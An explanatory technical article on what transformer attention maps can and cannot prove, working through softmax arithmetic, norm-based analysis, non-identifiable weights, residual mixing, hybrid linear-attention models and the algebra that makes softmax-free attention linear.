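# Attention maps as evidence of what a transformer aggregates, with and without softmax

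## What an attention map shows and what readers infer from it

An attention map is a grid of numbers from inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models and many image models. Each map describes one component of the network and one input, and each number is the weight one position in the input gives to another. Researchers plot these maps as heat maps and treat them as evidence of which words a model combined, where information moved inside it, and why it gave its answer.

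Attention is older than the transformer. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) traces its use in language processing to a translation system by Bahdanau and colleagues, who added it to a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. The transformer of 2017 dropped the recurrence, and attention proved enough for a state-of-the-art model. Attention was appealing partly because an otherwise opaque network now produced weights over its inputs that a person could look at. The survey calls each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the others, where a feature vector is one of the items being weighted. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), plotting attention became a standard way to explain a model's behaviour before later work challenged the assumption that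 a large weight marks an important input. Whether that assumption holds depends on what someone takes the map to prove, which is hard to judge without knowing how the weights are computed.

### One row, worked by hand

A transformer cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words in a text, or square patches in an image. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, at that token's position in the sequence. An attention component multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors, called the *query*, *key* and *value*. It compares the query from one position with the keys from all the positions that it can read, and the comparison determines how much of each value goes into the result.

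The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results to give the *score*. For example, in a sequence of three tokens with two-entry vectors, the third token's query might be (1, 2). If the first token's key is (1, 0), its score is 1×1 + 2×0 = 1. If the second token's key is (0, 1), its score is 2. If the third token's key is (1, −1), its score is 1 − 2 = −1.

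Scores can be negative and can add up to anything. Softmax attention turns them into proportions by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all the tokens read

| Token | Key | Value | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.26 |
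| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.71 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (2, 2) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The exponentials add up to about 10.48, and each *attention weight* is one exponential divided by that total. The weights are all positive, even the one that came from a negative score, and they sum to one apart from rounding. The component then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products. With unrounded weights, the sum is about (0.33, 0.78), which is the component's output for the third position.

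Real models do the same with longer vectors and for every position at once. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) gives the usual compact form, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the positions and d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √d, which the example leaves out, keeps the scores from growing with d. The attention map is the part in front of V, softmax(QKᵀ/√d).

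### From rows to a heat map

The weights 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04 are one row of an attention map. A full map has a row for each position that reads and a column for each position being read. Most language models generate text from left to right and block every position from reading the ones after it. The first token can therefore read only itself, and its row is 1, 0, 0 whatever its query is. Suppose the second token's query is (2, 0). Its scores are 2 for the first key and 0 for its own, and softmax turns these into 0.88 and 0.12.

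| Reading position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Colouring each cell by its number turns the table into a heat map, with a blank triangle at the upper right and dark squares where the weights are large. The darkest square, at the top left, is also the least informative, because the blocking rule alone determines its value. For image models, people often take a single row instead and arrange its weights in the shape of the picture, so that the brightness of each patch shows its weight.

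A *head* is one set of query, key and value matrices together with its map. A *layer* runs many heads side by side, and a model stacks many layers, so a single input yields many maps. Mondal and Jagtap describe a plotting tool by Vig with three levels of detail. One view draws the weights of a single head as lines between words, with thicker lines for larger weights. Another shows all heads and layers together. The most detailed view breaks a score into the entries of the query and key behind it. In the example, that view would show that the score of 2, which produces the darkest cell in the bottom row, comes entirely from the second entry of the two vectors (1×0 + 2×1). Some plots average the heads of a layer into one picture, but the averaged weights may not match the weights of any head.

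After the heads have run, the layer joins their outputs, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to the vector that already stood at that position. This addition is the *residual connection*. A small feed-forward network, which handles each position separately, then adds a result of its own. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, write the two steps as

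H = X + Mixer(Norm(X))

X′ = H + FFN(Norm(H))

where X holds the vectors that enter the layer, Norm rescales them, Mixer is the attention step and FFN the feed-forward network. The attention step is the only one here in which positions exchange anything, which is why its maps look like such good evidence. But the map has no cell for the bare X in the first line. Whatever a position already held passes straight on to the next layer, however the weights fall. The cell on the diagonal is something else: it gives the weight that a position puts on its own value vector.

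### Three claims a reader may draw from a map

Suppose a language model reads "The ticket to Oslo costs more than the ticket to Rome, so she flew to" and continues with "Rome". Someone plots the attention map of a head in one of the later layers and finds a weight of 0.7 in the last row, in the column for "Rome".

The most modest conclusion is that this head, on this input, built its output for the last position largely from the value vector at "Rome". This is an *aggregation claim*, a claim about one sum inside one layer. The evidence for it is the weights the layer computed and the value vectors they multiplied. Both are needed because a long vector with a small weight can still add a lot to the sum. One run of the model supplies both, so no experiment is needed.

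A *flow claim* is the stronger claim that information from the input word "Rome" reached the last position through this head. The map does not settle this, because its columns stand for positions, while the claim is about a word. In the first layer, the vector at a position roughly corresponds to the word there. Twenty layers later, the vector at "Rome" contains information that earlier heads moved there from positions to the left. It may carry the result of the price comparison, or something about Oslo, as well as or instead of the identity of the word.

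Mondal and Jagtap call this entanglement and describe two methods by Abnar and colleagues that try to undo it by calculation. Attention rollout multiplies the maps of successive layers together, treating each weight as the proportion in which two vectors mix. Attention flow treats the layers as a network of pipes, with the weights as capacities, and finds the largest flow between an input token and a later position. Both methods correlated better with the models' predictions than raw weights did. But both assume that a weight measures how much information passes, which is a large part of what anyone claiming information flow has to show. Direct evidence would come from changing the source word and checking whether the head's output changes at the destination, or from removing the link and checking what is lost later in the model.

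Readers may also make the *explanation claim*, that the model's output depended on this token. A map can mislead them in both directions. If "more" is replaced with "less" in the sentence about tickets, a competent model should switch its answer to "Oslo". The answer therefore depends on "more" at least as much as on any other word, but the head in question may give "more" a weight close to zero because an earlier layer has already carried the comparison to another position. A head may also draw heavily on a vector that later layers don't use, in which case the dark cell in the plot has no bearing on the answer.

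A formula in Eggen and colleagues' paper makes the gap fairly precise. Let A be one head's map and g the model's score for one possible answer. To a first approximation, the influence of the map on the answer is the sum, over all cells, of

Aᵢⱼ × ∂g/∂Aᵢⱼ

that is, each weight times the rate at which the answer's score would change if that weight changed. The heat map supplies the first factor only. The second depends on the values that the weight multiplies and on everything the network does afterwards. A weight of 0.7 with a rate of zero counts for nothing, and a weight of 0.04 with a steep rate may count for a lot. Eggen and colleagues grant that attention weights "do not directly determine model outputs", and when they build explanations from attention they multiply the weights by these rates, keep the products that favour the answer, and average over heads and layers.

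Even then, the formula describes only small changes around the model's actual state. It also concerns the weight in a cell, whereas the explanation claim is about a token, which may influence the output through many cells and layers. The most direct way to test such a claim is to remove or replace the token, see how the output changes, and compare the result with the effect of doing the same to other tokens. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights agree with this kind of evidence.

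What the three claims need, side by side:

| Claim | Content | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | This head mixed these vectors in these proportions | The layer's own weights and value vectors |
| Flow | Information from this input token arrived here | A change or cut at the source, with an effect at the destination |
| Explanation | The output depended on this token | A change to the token, with an effect on the output, compared with changes to other tokens |

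### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the model computed and *plausible* if it convinces the person who looks at it. It can be either one without the other. Suppose an image classifier has learned to recognise boats by the water around them. A faithful explanation of the label "boat" would highlight the water, but most viewers would think the explanation was faulty. They would find a map that outlined the hull more convincing, even though it would misrepresent what the classifier used.

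Attention maps over text have the same problem. When a head puts its weight on the word a human reader would have picked, the match doesn't show that the model reasons as the reader does, though it may seem to. A puzzling map, such as one with nearly all its weight on a comma, may still be an exact record of what the head did.

A design that Mondal and Jagtap review shows how easily plausibility can be confused with faithfulness. Qiang and colleagues built an image classifier, IA-ViT, in two parts. A predictor classifies the image from a special summary token. An interpreter receives the image patches without that token, passes them through a single attention head, and learns to reproduce the predictor's answers. Training also pushes the interpreter's attention to resemble the predictor's. The heat maps come from the interpreter, and Mondal and Jagtap report that they isolate objects such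 as a cat's face with very little background noise, which makes them plausible. The maps accurately record what the interpreter aggregates, but they are evidence about the predictor, whose classification people wanted explained, only as far as the two modules reach the same answers for the same reasons. Training them to give the same answers can't guarantee that. Qiang and colleagues also scored the maps by inserting and deleting parts of the image. These scores are evidence about faithfulness, which a clean outline is not, and IA-ViT scored better than methods applied after training.

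Eggen and colleagues use "faithfulness" in yet another sense. They defend attention-based explanations for their "architectural faithfulness", meaning that an explanation should draw on the mechanisms known to be central to the model. This is a reasonable preference but a weaker property, because an explanation can draw on the right mechanism and still be wrong about which token the output depended on.

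Whether an attention map is faithful depends on what it is meant to represent. A softmax map is faithful by construction to the mixing inside its own head, because the layer multiplies the values by exactly the weights in the map. Readers need further evidence to infer anything beyond that mixing.

### Models in which most layers form no map

Even this minimal guarantee requires a layer that computes a weight for each pair of positions. Linear attention drops the softmax, which lets the layer combine keys with values before any query comes in and keep the result in a *state*, a matrix whose size stays the same however long the text grows. Each query then acts on the whole state, so the layer never computes the grid of weights, though researchers can reconstruct one afterwards. This now affects widely used models. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) reports that three of every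 four layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 use linear attention, and four of the 40 layers in IBM's Granite-4.0-H use softmax.

Models that mix softmax and linear attention layers are called *hybrids*. People build them mostly to save memory. Softmax attention must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory on a long text, while a linear layer stores only a fixed-size state. Hybrids keep a few softmax layers because a fixed-size state is poor at recovering exact details from much earlier in the text. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of 72 hybrid models by Wang and colleagues, who found that the best ratios were between three and six linear layers for each softmax layer.

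As late as March 2026, *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (Ai2, 2026) said that the field had no consensus on whether the benefits of hybrids justified the cost of scaling them up. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) called it by far the largest open-weight model at the time and essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, the hybrid presented the year before in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 softmax layers, according to its model card, while Kimi Linear has 20 and 7, according to Raschka's *hybrid attention*.

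Ai2's 7-billion-parameter hybrid repeats a pattern of three linear layers and one softmax layer, according to its model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*. Ai2 then announced five small open models in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives their ratio of linear to softmax layers as four to one. It also reports Ai2's estimate that, at a context of 64,000 tokens, the largest Olmicro needs 1.55 GiB of memory, compared with 7.50 GiB for a model of the same size that uses softmax attention in every layer.

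| Model | Linear layers | Softmax layers | Share of layers that form a map | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H (1B and 7B) | 36 | 4 | 10% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Kimi Linear | 20 | 7 | 26% | Raschka |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 16 | 25% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 25% | *OLMo Hybrid 7B* |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 | 26% | Kimi |
| Olmicro | 4 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 20% | oaoage |

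The linear layers in these models belong to two families. Qwen3.5 and the Ai2 models use Gated DeltaNet, and the Kimi models use a refinement of it called Kimi Delta Attention. Granite uses Mamba-2, which comes from separate research on state-space models. Zeng and colleagues still count Mamba-2 as linear attention because it also keeps the past in a fixed-size state and updates it token by token. This is the property that matters for whether an attention map exists.

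On the same count, Su and colleagues' list of hybrids adds NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, the Zamba models, and Qwen3-Next, from which Qwen3.5 took its layer schedule. Nemotron-H places its softmax layers at partly irregular intervals, while Zamba2 inserts shared transformer blocks into a stack of Mamba-2 layers. NVIDIA's later Nemotron 3 Super also appears to be a hybrid, since the title of its 2026 report, cited in *HydraHead* (2026), describes it as a hybrid Mamba-Transformer. Such lists can include only models whose developers publish the architecture.

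The number of layers with attention maps is a rough guide to how much the maps leave out. Falcon-H1 runs softmax attention and Mamba-2 in parallel in each layer and adds their outputs, so every layer has attention maps, but they don't show the information that Mamba-2 moves between positions. Kimi K3 uses softmax attention in 24 layers and a different mechanism in the other 69. With 96 heads in each softmax layer, it produces 2,304 maps for a single input, none of which shows what the other 69 layers moved between positions.

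## What the algebra of softmax attention lets a weight prove

The softmax layers that hybrids keep still form attention maps, and part of what those maps prove follows from the definition alone. In a softmax head, the output at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, vⱼ is the value vector at j, and the sum runs over every position that i can read. The aggregation claim restates this line, so no experiment could overturn it.

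Because the weights are positive and sum to one, they also limit where the output can lie. In the three-token example, the output (0.33, 0.78) must lie inside the triangle with corners at the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). A weight close to one limits the output further. The distance from the output to vⱼ is at most 1 − αᵢⱼ times the distance from vⱼ to the farthest other value, so a head that puts 0.99 on one position nearly copies that position's value, unless some other value is very far away. A blocked position has a weight of exactly zero and adds nothing to the sum. Most cells in a real map lie between these extremes, where we can prove much less from the weight alone.

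### The size of what a weight multiplies

In the example, the first token's weight of 0.26 is more than seven times the third token's, which is 0.035 before rounding. But the third token's value, (2, 2), has a length of 2.83, while the first token's value has a length of 1. Multiplying each value by its weight gives a vector of length 0.10 for the third token and 0.26 for the first, so the first token's contribution is less than three times as long.

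Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this observation into a method, *norm-based analysis*. A head multiplies its weighted sum by an output matrix before the layer adds up the heads. Multiplying the sum by the matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term first, so the head's output is exactly

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

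Here xⱼ is the vector that enters the layer at position j, W_V and b_V produce the value, and W_O is the head's part of the output matrix. Each term αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) is the *contribution* of position j, and the method measures its length, or norm.

They tried it on BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads that reads a text in both directions at once. Its input contains separator tokens that mark where a passage ends. Clark and colleagues had found that separators receive very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions, and had guessed that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing useful to collect. On 992 Wikipedia sequences, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on a separator and the length of its transformed value. Separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors, and their contributions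 were small. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The dark stripe under the separator in a BERT heat map therefore shows the weights accurately but is a poor guide to what the heads added. Later work uses the term "attention sinks" for positions that attract weight regardless of their content.

Rare words had longer transformed values than common ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). In a German–English translation model, contributions matched source words to their translations better than weights did. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 25.0 for contributions and 29.8 for weights. Agreement with human alignments tests plausibility, though, so this result supports the method less directly than the algebra does.

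If a position's contribution has zero length, the position added nothing. A long contribution doesn't prove that the position changed the total much, because length doesn't measure direction and another position's contribution can cancel it. For example, contributions of (3, 0) and (−3, 0.1) from two positions are both long, but they sum to (0, 0.1). For a whole layer, the method sums a position's contributions over the heads before measuring the length, so the result accounts for cancellation between heads but not between positions.

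### Different weights, same output

Suppose two tokens have equal values. A head that gives them weights of 0.3 and 0.6 produces the same output as one that gives them 0.6 and 0.3, because only the total matters. The values don't even have to be equal. Add a fourth token with the value (1, 1) to the example, and two quite different sets of weights give the same result:

| Token | Value | Weights A | Weights B | Effective attention |
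|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Output | | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.9) |

The fourth value is the average of the other three, so moving 0.15 of attention weight from token 4 to the other tokens, 0.05 to each, leaves the output unchanged. The last column is for a proposed remedy, described below.

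Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such alternatives always exist once the text is long enough. Stack the transformed values of the n tokens that a position reads as the rows of a matrix T. If a is the row of weights, the head's output is aT. Adding a change ã to the weights leaves the output alone exactly when

ãT = 0

The changes that satisfy this equation make up the *null space* of T. Each row of T comes from a value vector with d_v entries, where d_v is the *head dimension*, so at most d_v rows can be linearly independent. When n is greater than d_v, some rows must be linear combinations of others, so a nonzero ã satisfies the equation.

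The new weights must also be weights that a softmax could output. To keep their sum at one, the entries of ã have to add up to zero. This is one more equation, and it raises the condition to

n > d_v + 1

The new weights must also be nonnegative. Softmax weights are strictly positive, so shrinking ã far enough always meets this requirement. Beyond the threshold, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output, so the weights are *non-identifiable*, meaning that the output does not determine them. The example has d_v = 2, so four tokens are the fewest that guarantee an alternative set of weights.

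BERT-base has a head dimension of 64, so it passes the threshold at 66 tokens. A head with 128 dimensions that reads 64,000 tokens has at least 63,871 independent directions in which its weights could shift without changing its output. In a model that reads from left to right, each row of the attention map covers one more token than the row above it, so the weights in the upper rows may be unique while those in the lower rows are not.

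Even when other weights would give the same output, the model computes one particular set, and an attention map shows that set directly. The claim about what the model aggregates therefore still holds, but a token's weight does not establish its importance. With weights A, the output did not depend on token 4 having a weight of 0.20, because 0.05 would have given the same output if the other weights had shifted to match. Norm-based analysis has the same weakness, since this change would shrink token 4's contribution to a quarter of its length without changing the output.

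Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) replied in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that alternative weights should count only if the head's queries and keys could produce them. The logarithm of a softmax weight is its score minus a constant for the row, and a matrix of scores built from keys with 64 entries has rank at most 64. They trained a classifier on film reviews and used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative maps per review for reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. Every alternative required scores of higher rank than the head could produce.

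This exposes a gap in the original proof, but it doesn't make the weights unique. Random alternatives will nearly always have a high rank, but a careful search might find some that don't. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that weights can still be non-unique and proposed shorter keys or longer values to make them more identifiable. Shorter keys did no harm on these simple tasks. With single-entry keys, the ordinary version of their model classified 88.4% of the film reviews correctly, compared with 80.3% for 64-entry keys.

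Brunner and colleagues suggested a different remedy, *effective attention*, which subtracts the part of each row of weights that lies in the null space. All rows that give the same output then reduce to the same numbers, which identify that output uniquely but no longer record the proportions in which the head mixed the values. In the last column of the table, token 1 has a negative weight, the weights add up to 0.55, and token 3, which had the smallest weight in set A, has the largest.

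To restore those lost properties, Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, use a slightly different projection that keeps each row's sum at one, and they offer a proof that its weights are never negative. The proof fails, since for three tokens with the one-entry value vectors 2, 0 and 1 and weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the projection gives 0.76, −0.09 and 0.33. Their experiments don't depend on that claim. Weights that other researchers had built to differ from a model's own while giving the same predictions had the same projection as the model's weights, within numerical precision. Swapping one projection for another changed the predictions.

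Removing the null-space part considerably changes the patterns in real attention maps. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, fine-tuned BERT-base on five sentence tasks and sorted its maps by visual pattern. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, 27.9% of the ordinary maps were vertical stripes, but only 11.5% of the effective ones were. Block patterns, in which attention stays within each of the two sentences, rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. The separator lost its prominence in four of the five tasks, which is consistent with the norm-based result. The two methods gave different results for the classification token at the start of the input. It kept its effective attention, but norm-based analysis found that it contributed little. The two studies used different versions of BERT on different texts, so the difference may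 not come from the methods alone.

### What a column stands for after the first layer

The argument so far covers only one head, but a flow claim also has to connect the column to an input word, and that connection weakens with depth. Brunner and colleagues measured this in BERT-base on 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset. They calculated how sensitive each vector inside the model was to small changes in every input token, and expressed each sensitivity as a share of the total. The token at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, 30% of the vectors were more sensitive to some other token than to their own.

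Reading columns as words still has some support. With a learned linear transformation, the researchers could identify the correct input token from a last-layer vector 93% of the time. In the ticket example, the late vector at "Rome" would probably still be recognisable as "Rome", but the map of a head that reads it would look the same whether the head used the word's identity or the rest of the mixture.

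The map also has no cell for the residual connection. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended their decomposition to include it and the layer normalisation that follows it in BERT. They then calculated a *mixing ratio*, which is the length of everything that arrives from other positions, divided by the sum of that length and the length of what the position keeps of its own vector. The weight-based versions use shares of weight instead of lengths. The last column shows RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT.

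| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and transformed values | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with the residual counted as half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, transformed values and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Measured this way, about four fifths of the average result is the position's own earlier vector, although the raw map makes it look as if BERT builds almost every vector out of other positions. The half-and-half assumption in the middle row, which comes from the work behind attention rollout, overstates the mixing by more than a factor of two. Mixing varies widely around the average, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base.

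The apparent conflict between a mixing ratio of 18.8% and a token's share of its own vector dropping to 30.6% after a single layer is partly due to how the two are calculated. Brunner and colleagues measure the sensitivity to each of the other tokens separately and then add the results, whereas the mixing ratio adds the other positions' vectors first, so opposing vectors cancel. The sensitivities also include the effect of the feed-forward network, which the mixing ratio leaves out.

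Even in this exact decomposition, the length of a position's contribution does not measure how much the result would change if that contribution were removed. Layer normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole sum, so removing one contribution would rescale all the others.

Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, include the feed-forward network in the calculation. They move a layer's inputs step by step from a neutral baseline to their actual values and add up the effects, once for the attention step and once for the rest of the layer. Multiplying the two results for each head and summing over heads should give the same result as applying the procedure to the whole layer. On BERT-base, the agreement depended heavily on the baseline for the attention step, while switching between the two best baselines for the feed-forward part made almost no difference. The algebra doesn't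 determine the baseline, which is a choice about what "no input" means. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions of this kind.

### Why a query and a key matched

Different query-key comparisons can produce the same attention weight. In the three-token example, the second token's score of 2 came entirely from the second entry of its key. If the key were (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the score would still be 2, but it would come from the first entry, and the bottom row of the map would be identical. If one entry stood for grammatical number and the other for topic, the same weight could come from either feature.

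The score itself can be taken apart, because a dot product distributes over sums. If the query is a sum of parts qₐ and the key a sum of parts k_b, then

score = Σₐ Σ_b qₐ · k_b

and each term shows how much one pairing of parts added. The open question is which parts to use. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) takes them from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few recognisable features, and leaves the effects of normalisation aside. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the directions in which queries and keys must align for a given feature. Its method also gives the part of the score that the known features fail to explain, a useful check on any story about why a head attends where it does.

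*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the model's weight matrices instead of its vectors. In one example, four parts of the key matrix are active at an opening angle bracket, and two of them also respond to other opening delimiters, such as round brackets and quotation marks. The matching query seems to depend partly on information about a closing bracket that an earlier attention layer passed along. The heat map would show a dark cell at the opening bracket but not the earlier layer's contribution.

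However, these sums explain only the scores, which softmax then converts into weights. A part that adds 1 to a token's score multiplies that token's exponential by about 2.72, but the effect on its weight depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

### Separating the effect of weights from the effect of values

A token influences a head through both its key and its value. Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, give an exact formula for what happens when both change. If the weights go from αⱼ to α′ⱼ and each value changes by εⱼ, the head's output changes by

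Σⱼ (α′ⱼ − αⱼ)vⱼ + Σⱼ αⱼεⱼ + Σⱼ (α′ⱼ − αⱼ)εⱼ

The sums are the effect of the new weights on the old values, the effect of the new values under the old weights, and an interaction between the two changes. The interaction can be the largest of them. In the three-token example, suppose the third token's key changes so that its score rises from −1 to 1, and its value changes from (2, 2) to (2, 0). The second entry of the head's output then behaves like this:

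| Change to token 3 | Second entry of the output | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | |
| Key only | 1.00 | +0.22 |
| Value only | 0.71 | −0.07 |
| Both | 0.58 | −0.20 |

Adding the separate effects would predict a rise of 0.15, but the entry falls by 0.20 because the new key increases the token's attention weight while its new value no longer supplies what the old value did. An analysis that treats the weights and values separately would get the direction of the change wrong.

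Huang and colleagues tested how much this matters in two small Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the stored keys and values of selected stretches of text and predicted how far the model's preference between answers would move. The formula is exact only for the head's own output, so they extrapolated the effect on the answer from a gradient taken in the unedited run, then checked the predictions by running the edited model. Leaving out the interaction made the prediction error at least nine times as large in all six settings. In one, the average error was 0.108 without the interaction and 0.008 with it.

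Another way to isolate the values is to change only them. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of why language models prefer some numbers to others, replaced the stored values at certain positions in layers 32 and 33 and left the keys unchanged. A single head accounted for about 82% of the resulting effect in layer 33, though this was only 36% of the shift the researchers set out to explain. In layer 32, the queries and keys were the same before and after the swap, so the attention maps there could not have changed.

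## Reordering Q(KᵀV): why removing softmax makes attention linear

A softmax head multiplies Q by Kᵀ, applies softmax to the resulting scores and multiplies the weights by V. Without the softmax, the head computes QKᵀV and can do either multiplication first. Computing KᵀV first gives the same output without producing the scores.

### The same output in two orders

Let Q and K have n rows and d columns, and let V have n rows and d_v columns, with one row per token. The entry of (QKᵀ)V in row i and column m is the left side of

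Σⱼ (Σₐ Qᵢₐ Kⱼₐ) Vⱼₘ = Σₐ Qᵢₐ (Σⱼ Kⱼₐ Vⱼₘ)

and the right side is the same entry of Q(KᵀV). Both sides add up the products Qᵢₐ Kⱼₐ Vⱼₘ over every j and a, only in a different order, so they are equal. This is the associativity of matrix multiplication.

In the three-token example, the third token's scores are 1, 2 and −1. Used directly as weights, they give 1×(1, 0) + 2×(0, 1) − 1×(2, 2) = (−1, 0). The other order starts with the keys and values:

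KᵀV = [[3, 2], [−2, −1]]

Multiplying the query (1, 2) by KᵀV then adds the first row once and the second row twice, which gives (3, 2) + 2×(−2, −1) = (−1, 0). Both orders give this result, which differs from the (0.33, 0.78) that softmax attention gave for the same vectors.

The orders differ in what they cost. The last two rows of the table take 64,000 tokens and vectors with 128 entries.

| | (QKᵀ)V | Q(KᵀV) |
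|---|---|---|
| Size of the first product | n × n | d × d_v |
| Multiplications for the first product | n²d | n·d·d_v |
| Multiplications for the second product | n²d_v | n·d·d_v |
| Total | n²(d + d_v) | 2n·d·d_v |
| Total in the numerical case | 1.05 trillion | 2.1 billion |
| Numbers in the first product | 4.1 billion | 16,384 |

The second total grows in proportion to n, hence the name *linear attention*. The totals are equal at n = 2d·d_v/(d + d_v), which is d when keys and values have the same length. If both have 128 entries, the second order takes less computation for sequences longer than 128 tokens. A model that processes tokens from left to right needs only the lower half of the grid, so the totals are equal at about twice that length.

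The idea is older than the transformer. De Brébisson and Vincent (2016), in *A Cheap Linear Attention Mechanism with Fast Lookups and Fixed-Size Representations*, dropped the softmax from the attention of a recurrent network. Their network turned a news article of about 750 words into a 100 × 100 matrix, which it could query any number of times with the same amount of computation each time. It answered questions about the articles clearly better than a network without attention, but worse than one with softmax. Chen, Kalantidis and colleagues (2018), in *A²-Nets*, later wrote out both orders of multiplication for an attention block over video. For 32 frames of 28 × 28 positions, the grid QKᵀ took more than 2 GB of memory and the small matrix KᵀV about 1 MB.

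### Why softmax blocks the step

In softmax(QKᵀ)V, we must apply softmax to QKᵀ before multiplying by V, so we cannot compute KᵀV first. Softmax also divides by a total that depends on all the keys.

The division by the total is the smaller of these obstacles. The total is the same for the whole row, so a layer could add up the values times their exponentials and divide once at the end. The exponential is what keeps the query inside the sum over tokens. To take the query out, the layer would need a function φ that turns a vector into a list of L numbers and satisfies

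exp(q · k) = φ(q) · φ(k)

No function can turn queries and keys into finite lists of numbers whose dot product always equals exp(q·k), even when each query and key has a single entry. If lists of L numbers sufficed, any table of exp(qᵢkⱼ) would be the product of a matrix with L columns and a matrix with L rows, so its rank would be at most L. But for the queries 0, 1, …, L and any L + 1 different keys, the rows of the table are 1, xⱼ, xⱼ², …, xⱼᴸ, where xⱼ = exp(kⱼ). This is a Vandermonde matrix, which has rank L + 1 because the xⱼ are all different. For L = 1, the queries 0 and 1 and the keys 0 and 1 give [[1, 1], [1, e]], and neither row is a multiple of the other. Using separate functions for queries and keys would not help, since the same bound on the rank would apply.

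An infinite list of features can reproduce the exponential. The exponential of a score s is 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 and so on, and each power of s is itself a dot product between a list computed from the query and one computed from the key. For vectors with two entries, the lists for s² have the form (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, therefore write softmax attention as an infinite sum of linear attentions with larger and larger states. Plain linear attention corresponds to the first-power term, s.

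Stopping the series early gives a linear attention that approximates softmax attention, and its accuracy depends on the size of the scores. *Expanding Attention* (Huang, 2026) tested this on random vectors with 16 entries, scaled so that every score lay between −0.5 and 0.5. Stopping after s² gave an error of 0.065% with 153 features. On a CPU, the method became faster than softmax at about 728 tokens, and at 8,192 tokens it took 34 milliseconds, compared with 701 for softmax.

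*HLA* (2026) reports that the same series fits poorly when the scores are of realistic size. Its correlation with the softmax weights was only 0.36, even with 8,385 features. This happens because 1 + s + s²/2 rises again as s falls below −1. A key with a score of −4 gets a weight of 5, the same as a key with a score of 2, whereas the exponential gives the second key about 400 times the weight of the first.

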